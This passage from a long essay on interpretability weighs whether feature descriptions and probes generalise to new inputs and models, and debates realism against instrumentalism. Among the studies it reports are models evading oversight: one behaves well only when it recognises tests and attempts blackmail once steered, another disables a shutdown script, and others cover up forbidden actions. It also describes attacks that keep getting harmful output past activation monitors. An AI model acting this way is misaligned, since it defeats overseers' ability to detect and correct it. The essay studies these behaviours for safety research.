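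Modular addition comes closer than any other case in this field to universality in the physicist's sense, because a theorem explains why a few spacings are enough. But the theorem assumes that neurons respond in waves and doesn't explain why training makes them do so. Networks that have one hidden layer and don't learn where to place the numbers use every available spacing (29 for a modulus of 59) instead of a few. Adding a layer or letting the network learn the placement changes this, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

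### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Nobody can write down a full algorithm for most of what a language model does, so Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without first specifying it. To compare networks A and B, they create a variant of A by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task. They then check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's, allowing for linear transformations, and repeat the test starting from B.

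If A and B use the same algorithm, each network should be closer to its own variant only half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 at that rate and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant. If a network is closer to its own variant in 90% of comparisons, the score is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can detect partial similarity as well as exact matches.

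Earlier studies found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to work out who receives a gift in a sentence. In a later comparison on this task, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If the within-family result holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

However, models within a family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. A variant of A also starts from A's weights, so it begins more similar to A than B does. And before using the method, researchers have to work out which parts of a network are unimportant for the task, which is already part of the interpretation.

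### Do all models converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations approach a single statistical model of the reality behind their data, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues compared which items different models represent as similar to one another.

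Two models could agree completely about which items are similar and still have no features in common by the cosine test, because rotating all of a network's activations changes their directions but preserves the distances between them. Later evidence is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Lan and colleagues that the spaces spanned by autoencoder features are similar across language models. But Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2 and Pythia models had clearly distinguishable representations on the gift task, even though both were trained on large amounts of human text.

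The main objection to the hypothesis is that models may converge because people made all their data. Photographs mostly show medium-sized objects that someone thought worth photographing, and text describes the world in human concepts. A defender can reply that models should converge more as we add satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. But these data also come from instruments that people designed, based on human theories about what to measure. There is also a selection effect, because researchers are more likely to notice a shared feature if they already have a word for it.

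This objection is strong against the claim that models discover how reality itself divides up. It weakens explanations of current language models much less, since those models all learn from human data. If they have similar features because they share data, we should expect the similarity to end when the data differs enough. A system that learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, for example, might have few of the same features. We could test this by training networks of one design on very different data and seeing which features they still share.

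### Several routes to the same answer

Multiple realizability can also occur inside one network. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla while it recalled facts. They compared how much a layer's output directly raised the right answer's score with how much the score fell when they removed the layer. Removing some layers that contributed a lot made little difference, because later layers typically restored about 70% of the loss. For example, if a layer adds 10 to the right answer's score, removing it might lower the score by only 3.

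The repair happened because other attention layers contributed more and some late layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. The model could do this even though its training, unlike that of the network in Redwood's example, had not switched parts off at random.

Self-repair counts against an explanation that assigns a fact to a particular layer, such as "layer 18 retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital of France". But it could support an explanation in terms of features. Suppose the final layers output "Paris" whenever a Paris feature is strong, and the feature returns to full strength whichever layer supplies it. If we hold the feature's strength constant, changing which layer supplies it doesn't affect the output, so the explanation meets Woodward's condition for leaving the layer out.

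However, the 70% figure measures recovery of the answer, not of any feature. If the backup reaches "Paris" through unrelated activations, the feature explains only one of two mechanisms, and evidence about it won't apply to the other, as with Kim's two kinds of jade. To test this, we could remove the layer and check whether the feature regains its strength in later layers, then suppress the feature too and check whether the model still answers correctly.

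Some evidence suggests that a model can bypass a feature in this way. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. The attacks still produced harmful output more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. The researchers retrained a monitor after each attack, but new attacks kept defeating it for more than 70 rounds. The attacks changed only the input, so a single network can give the same harmful output with or without the pattern that a monitor has learned to detect, although ordinary prompts may never produce activations that evade the monitor.

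## Whether feature descriptions predict behaviour in new situations

An explanation of a model's behaviour should also apply to prompts that nobody has tested. A monitor that works on ordinary prompts but fails under attack summarises the prompts its builders tested well, but it doesn't meet this standard. If we say that a model refused a request because a certain feature was active, we are making two predictions that could be wrong: that the model will refuse a new request that activates the feature, and that it will stop refusing if we suppress the feature.

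Geiger and colleagues demanded that an explanation cover unseen inputs, further training and tasks with no sharp boundary, such as summarising a text or detecting toxic language. They think an algorithm helps with these only if the network can apply it to new inputs. For example, a network that checks prices in dollars has to convert prices in pounds into values that the same check can use. A failed prediction may mean that the description was too broad rather than false. If the child in their example failed with arrows, they would say that her internal variable represents sameness only within some limited domain.

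### Predicting when a model will answer correctly

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used algorithms to predict a model's mistakes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on five tasks for which earlier researchers had proposed at least part of an algorithm. With distributed alignment search, they located the algorithms' intermediate variables in the model:

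| Task | Variable | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two people receives a gift | Whether the answer is the first or second name | 9–12 |
| Say whether a price lies within a range | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 8–10 |
| (same task) | Whether the price is below the upper bound | 11–12 |
| Name the country a city is in | The country | 13–14 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option | 17 |
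| Obey an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | 18 |

To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they test whether the variable does its usual job. They call this counterfactual simulation:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on the new question and record the variable's value.
3. Copy this value into the model's runs on several of the earlier questions.
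4. Measure how often the answers come out as the algorithm implies.

Suppose the new question is whether an item priced at £8 costs between £5 and £12. In an earlier question, the price was $3 and the range was $5 to $12, so the answer was no. If we copy the variable that records whether the price is above the lower bound from the new question into the earlier one, the earlier answer should change to yes. If it stays no, the model probably hasn't handled the price in pounds in its usual way, and we should expect it to get the new question wrong.

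Huang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other is an ordinary probe, trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

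On questions like those in the training data, the simpler methods often did as well or better. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on price ranges and counterfactual simulation 0.907. On the exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues then changed details of the prompts that shouldn't affect the answers. The results for seven of their ten changes are below, using whichever of four measures of confidence did best:

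| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Gift, names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Country, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Country, example cities all from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam, extra distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
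| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by about 14% over earlier methods. Its score also stayed high as the questions got harder for the model. When the example cities in the prompt were Vietnamese, the model named the right country 89% of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. When the example cities were in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

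The located variables seem to account for part of this advantage. On the gift task, Huang and colleagues trained one probe on the located variable and another on the rest of the activations. With Chinese names, the first probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.81, while the second's fell from 0.74 to 0.54, close to guessing. Many parts of a network's activations correlate with right answers on familiar questions, but the parts that help produce the answer are more likely to stay correlated on unfamiliar ones.

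However, some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Counterfactual simulation can also miss a mistake in the variable itself. If the model has learned the wrong country for a city, the wrong answer still follows from the variable in the usual way, so the test passes. The method also needs someone to propose an algorithm first, and there is no agreed algorithm for deception.

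### Sparse autoencoders on shifted inputs

Sparse autoencoders produce features without anyone first proposing an algorithm that the network might implement. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features help detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. They expected that a detector using only a few features would do better than an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

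Researchers trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful training prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. They tested the detectors on other datasets and new jailbreaks. They also paired alarming text with new harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

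Some of the loss in probe performance comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction, before anyone selects features. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. What the autoencoder leaves out therefore matters more in new situations, and a test on familiar data alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

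Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even for the model. Or the autoencoder may have missed the right features. It may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case using few features wouldn't favour the real ones. They suspect a mixture of these, so the result is stronger evidence against the tool than against the existence of suitable features. The features also helped expose a flaw in the training data, a benefit that the scores don't reflect. One feature that responded to question marks separated the harmful and harmless training prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training, which probably helped the linear probe too.

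One task might be unrepresentative, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to basketball players. They tried several kinds of detector and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding autoencoder detectors to the options slightly lowered the average score when data was plentiful, and gave no meaningful improvement when it was scarce or unbalanced. They also built eight tests with shifted inputs, such as translated text or altered names, on which ordinary probes often generalised better than autoencoder detectors.

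Autoencoder detectors that could use every word of a prompt beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets when the probes used only the activations at the last word, but on just 8.7% when the probes could use the whole prompt too. The two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, add in their summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about.

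These failures may occur partly because sparse autoencoders miss many of a model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data made from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from this artificial data, but the result suggests that an autoencoder's failure to find a feature for harmful intent is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

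### Turning a feature up

A label also implies a prediction about interventions. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, turning it up should make the model write about the bridge, whatever the user asked for. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a response that fails completely on any of these gets zero. They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text:

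| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

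Prompting is a strong baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. But the features also did worse than the difference between average activations, which requires only a small set of labelled examples. The two autoencoder rows differ in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. Choosing the feature that best matched the examples, whatever its label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoders often had a suitable feature under another label. This didn't improve steering, though. Counting words also detected the concepts almost as well, so a score of 0.917 doesn't show that a feature tracks more than vocabulary.

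In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) think that *AxBench* was unfair to autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them to tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each remaining feature. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. This is good evidence that poor labels and settings caused part of the earlier failure. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result shows what well-chosen features can do, but is much weaker evidence about whether to trust a typical label.

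### Deception and other vague concepts

Deception has no sharp boundary. It can include lying in a role-play, hiding an illegal trade from a manager, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A probe trained on one of these is most useful if it also detects the others.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to detect deception in role-plays by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested it on other datasets. Its AUCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, but only 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. Probes trained on data from the new situations scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction.

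They then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the data varies most. A probe restricted to about 14 of the first 100 components scored 0.832 on sandbagging, even though its weights still came only from role-plays. Choosing these components required labelled examples of sandbagging, and an auditor facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have labelled examples of it.

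A language model described each component from the role-plays where it was highest and lowest, then rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Using only the 19 top-rated components raised the score on the harder insider-trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881, without any examples from that dataset. The score on sandbagging rose only to 0.662. This is a rare case where verbal descriptions of activations improved predictions about a new situation. However, it involves one model and one source of training data, and Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the components affect what the model does.

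Perfect transfer can be weak evidence when the test examples closely resemble the training examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography detected the model's lies about science and history with an AUC of 1.000. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The role-play probe's 0.706 comes from a more demanding test.

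Other results from 2026 are mixed. Tsatsos (2026) reports in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that Bergen and colleagues trained probes on synthetic examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The probes also worked in evaluations they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues, however, found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word counts worked as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

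Probes can transfer well when the concept is precise. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions, trained on one exam and applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, a harder science test. They reached 67.8% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% on GPT-OSS, where guessing gives 25%. Training them further on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions barely improved accuracy, although 19 may be too few to help.

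For vague concepts, even a low score is hard to interpret. A model might represent lying in character and deliberately failing a test (sandbagging) as two different things. If so, the role-play probe could miss sandbagging and still accurately detect lying in character, and our mistake would be calling it a deception probe. Smith and colleagues raise a similar possibility about harmful intent, which may depend on the values of the people who label the data.

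### After further training

So far only the inputs have changed. A description that survives new inputs can still fail when fine-tuning changes the weights.

Tsatsos tested this with four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each has two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means further training on about 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied the probes unchanged to the successors. Many of the safe requests in the data use alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

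The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by only −0.015 to +0.053.

A probe can keep working after the direction it was trained on has rotated. If the French direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) rotates by 30 degrees towards the third neuron, it becomes about (0.52, 0.69, 0.5). If French and English texts differ by 2 along the new direction, a probe that still uses the old one will measure a difference of 2 × cos 30°, or about 1.73. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, so it needn't fall. By the same calculation, the old probes in the distilled models should keep 82 to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe requests, and they kept 88 to 98%. Distillation also rotated 38 directions unrelated to safety by similar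 amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

The probes still worked after the weights changed, but it is less clear what they were detecting. On the prompts with alarming words, they beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20. On the second set, they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20 and wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They may have been partly detecting a representation of text that sounds dangerous.

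Autoencoder features seem to persist less reliably. In a 2024 study cited by Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on base models to the matching chat models. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary recovered 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. Such percentages can hide a substantial loss, as with the reconstructions of Llama's activations. For a small Gemma model, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries from base models reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8% worse across three families of models. The features remained relevant but activated in different patterns, so a label written for the base model may no longer describe when the feature is active.

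None of these measurements shows that a feature keeps its role, because a probe can read information that later layers have stopped using. Prakash and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2024. They traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property, and found that the same components did this after fine-tuning, only more strongly. But Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that how a model computes refusals depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. We should therefore be more cautious about features that later training directly targets, which probably include many that matter for safety.

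Whether a detector works on a new model also depends on whether the models share a base model. The sleeper-agent detector of MacDiarmid and colleagues worked on models with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not across base models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes probes that identify which of five hidden concepts a model has been fine-tuned on. The probes transferred between two fine-tuning methods and across many kinds of prompt. This suggests that the information they detect isn't specific to one prompt or fine-tuning method, but not that an unrelated model would encode it the same way.

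A probe fitted before fine-tuning can be hard to interpret afterwards. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, with AUCs on held-out data of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B, and then applied the same probes to fine-tuned versions of the models. If a probe's score for a false statement rises after fine-tuning, the model may now represent the statement as true, or the direction that represents truth in its activations may have changed. One way to tell is to check whether the probe still separates true statements from false ones on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

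### Correlates and bad labels

Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that could distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space, so deleting the last character of each text might have ruined the prediction. It would therefore be a mistake to call the feature a detector of machine writing, though it probably does detect punctuation.

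A wrong label can also hide a useful feature. Another feature in the same study picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted the label would have predicted the wrong behaviour, and might have concluded that the model had no feature for Italy. A high score isn't enough reason to trust a label either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for trained and random Pythia models of many sizes, a result like the one for the random-weight GPT-2.

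We can find out which kind of error we are dealing with by testing the proposed meaning separately from whatever usually accompanies it. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but after translation into French the score fell to 0.64. A better description is that the feature responds to the English phrase, because this also predicts what should happen in other languages, whereas adding "except in French" to the original label would only record the failure. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on its translation into any of the 15 languages they tried.

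## The view that feature descriptions are only useful tools

We can correct the label on the "living rooms" feature without deciding whether the model really has such a feature, and an instrumentalist thinks we never have to decide. An instrumentalist can point out that autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations differently, that several algorithms can fit one small network, and that the best dictionary depends on the task. If two descriptions both predict what the model will do, an instrumentalist uses the more convenient one and thinks there is no further question about which is true.

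The instrumentalist accepts that the directions exist but doubts whether some of them are parts of the network in a sense in which the others are not. In the three-neuron layer, (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction, but so is every other list of three numbers whose squares sum to one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. In a network, though, researchers can already read every activation exactly, so better measurements won't resolve the instrumentalist's doubt.

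The tools also have built-in assumptions. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that features are directions and that few are active at once. Designs that keep only the strongest features also rely on the assumption that weak features are rarely important. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists, accept that no method avoids such assumptions. Finding sparse, linear features with a sparse autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network consists of them.

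### Accepting a theory without believing it

The best-known modern defence of this attitude is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen thought that statements about electrons were true or false, whereas some earlier instrumentalists held that they were neither, and were only devices for calculation. But he thought scientists don't need to know whether such statements are true. In his view, a theory need only be empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable things is true. A scientist can accept a theory and plan experiments with it while believing only that it is empirically adequate.

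Empirical adequacy is still a demanding standard, because it covers events that nobody has observed. To meet it, a feature description would have to be right about the model's behaviour on every possible prompt. Believing that a description meets this standard already goes far beyond the evidence. Van Fraassen's caution about unobservable things therefore doesn't make it easier to generalise from tested prompts to untested ones.

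He also argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the right answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. "Why did the model refuse?" might mean "why did it refuse this request and not a similar one?" or "why did it refuse outright instead of giving a partial answer?" Citing a weapons feature might answer the first question but not the second. A realist can agree with all of this, because our interests determine only which question we ask, not whether the weapons feature made the difference.

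### Explaining with falsehoods

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they contribute to understanding and aren't merely errors to be corrected. An instrumentalist can say the same about features. Perhaps networks don't really add up a few clean directions, but we may understand them better by pretending that they do.

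The ideal gas law is accurate when what it leaves out has little effect. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, it overestimates the pressure by about half a percent. At carbon dioxide's critical point, where the molecules are crowded together, it predicts 3.6 times the actual pressure. Physicists know which of the law's assumptions are false, so they could expect it to fail there without testing it.

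An autoencoder's reconstruction is an idealisation too, since it treats the remainder as zero. The remainder is not zero, and omitting it makes the model's predictions of text worse. The omission may be harmless for some other outcomes, but nobody has a theory of which ones. The gas law explains how gases behave under certain conditions because the details it omits make almost no difference there. A realist can accept this, since it is a fact about gases. Idealisation therefore shows that a description can explain without being true in every respect, but not that explaining is only a matter of being useful.

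### A network need not be made of features

In 2024, Lewis Smith, who later led Google DeepMind's tests of feature-based detectors for harmful requests, questioned what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network represents everything it uses as features, which are directions that each have one meaning people can understand, so a large enough catalogue of them would describe the network completely. Some researchers hoped to make a model safe by checking every entry in such a catalogue.

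Smith doubted that the world divides into simple concepts for the catalogue to list. It isn't clear, for instance, whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds. With enough features, an autoencoder could give every training example its own entry, which would make the catalogue complete but useless. Even a direction with a precise function might not correspond to any meaning in the text. For example, many computer programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter is essential but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone trying to label it from examples of text would fail.

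His most interesting argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move on the imagined board, which is the same problem. At some point the player must simply be able to choose without consulting another representation. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

Smith applies the idea to AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through future positions. If AlphaZero prefers one move because the positions that follow from it turned out better on average, we can find the number that records the preference, but there may be no place in the system that records the reason. AlphaZero's search runs outside its network, so the example shows that a system can work this way, but not that language models do. Smith would be surprised to find a literal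 search of this kind in a language model's weights.

He later wrote that he had been too cautious and should have called the hypothesis wrong. He still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model. His argument counts against realism about features, but it doesn't support instrumentalism about high-level descriptions in general. For example, "AlphaZero compares moves by searching" is a true description of what the program does.

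Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire also rejects the autoencoder's catalogue, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its meaningful parts. On this view, most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and gained the others by extending it. In one model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

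If that is right, the instrumentalist can no longer say that our tools create the units, because the neurons were already there. But the percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron with a clear meaning may also have little effect on the output, so supporting the claim requires intervening on neurons as well as labeling them.

### A change of priorities

While this debate continued, two leading interpretability teams turned from complete explanations to practical tools. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, including Smith, announced the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They want researchers to judge progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that resemble the problems people expect with future ones. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to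 discover it.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting the vector from the activations raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a partial understanding was enough.

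It was enough to show that the 0% was misleading. But it is harder to say whether the model would misbehave 8% of the time outside tests, because the vector may have changed other things too. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but unlike the successful one, they didn't lead it to attempt blackmail. Nanda and colleagues warn that a tool can pass the wrong test. For example, they say a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

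Another of their investigations didn't use the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is an explanation by Woodward's standard, but it leaves out how the network weighed the two instructions.

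In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and fully explain how the parts interact. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey wants to find out why.

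Some of the new tools translate activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model. The descriptions still helped auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the auditors supported these findings with other methods.

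An instrumentalist would be happy with this tool as long as it keeps finding problems. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the descriptions may describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. It also predicts that if researchers judge all work by scores on tasks, they will keep whatever raises the scores and neglect work that produces understanding. This is a real risk, although Nanda and colleagues do allow a proxy task to be a test of a prediction from a proposed explanation.

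A team can adopt these priorities without being instrumentalist. Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't rule out that it will succeed. Someone might believe that models have real features and still expect the search for all of them to take too long. Lindsey's reasons even lean towards realism, because anyone who investigates what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a system assumes that some answers are correct and others are not.

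### An explanation already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to say what makes an answer correct. They argue that a network can do well on new inputs only if it has learned some regularity in its training data, because memorised answers wouldn't help. The internal steps that use this regularity explain the network's output, whether or not anyone has described them. On this view, researchers extract an explanation that the network already contains, and we can judge their description by how well it matches that explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that networks also memorise some answers and sometimes rely on collections of rough rules.

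They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A description is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Suppose a network takes two positive numbers, x and y, and computes x² − y². For 5 and 3, we could square both and subtract, which gives 25 − 9 = 16. We could also multiply their sum by their difference, which gives 8 × 2 = 16. Both descriptions are behaviourally faithful, but if the network's hidden activations are 8 and 2, only the second seems explanatorily faithful.

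But we can also recover the first description from those activations. Half of 8 + 2 is 5, half of 8 − 2 is 3, and squaring these gives 25 and 9. If we allow this translation, the first description matches the hidden activations too. Explanatory faithfulness therefore requires a limit on which translations are allowed. Sutter and colleagues' theorem raised the same difficulty for causal abstraction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a model's internal explanation is unique. That is hard to reconcile with the tens of thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network, unless some further condition rules most of them out.

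Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the instrumentalist that the best description depends on its purpose. A safety guarantee, for example, needs a more precise description than a crude intervention does. But this concedes little to instrumentalism, because a description can be wrong about the network whatever its purpose.

Their programme also depends on what they call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. If the conjecture is false, a network might contain a real explanation that is no use to anyone, and a realist would have to rely on the same tools as everybody else.

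### Why a tool keeps working

Realists have an older argument that doesn't require saying exactly what an explanation must match. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, if a feature description keeps making correct predictions about new kinds of prompt, the obvious explanation is that the description is roughly right about the network.

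Van Fraassen replied that scientists abandon theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones are successful. This explains past success well. Suppose 1,000 detectors each guess at random on ten yes-or-no cases. On average, about one will get all ten right. Selection fully explains its perfect record, but we should expect it to get only five of the next ten right. If it gets all ten right again, selection doesn't explain why.

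Success on new cases still doesn't show that the whole description is true. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits, which real electrons don't do. Yet the model gave the right wavelengths for hydrogen's light. Bohr also used it to argue, correctly, that certain lines in starlight came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons, and not from hydrogen, as astronomers had thought. For ordinary helium, however, a simple version of the model predicts that removing an electron takes 28.9 electronvolts, while the measured value is 24.6.

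Bohr's model succeeded with single-electron atoms because their energy levels really are spaced as he proposed. A realist can believe in the levels without believing in the orbits, but nobody in 1913 could be sure which part of the model was responsible for its success. The same problem arises when a deception monitor works on a new dataset, because it may be detecting an aim to mislead, false statements, or just a familiar style of writing.

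Results on unfamiliar prompts give the realist some support. The variables that Huang and colleagues had located by intervention still predicted a model's mistakes much better than the rest of its activations did. An instrumentalist can prefer such variables simply because they make better tools. But the instrumentalist then has to find out which variables the network uses, and that leaves the two sides little to disagree about.

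### Dennett's noisy bars

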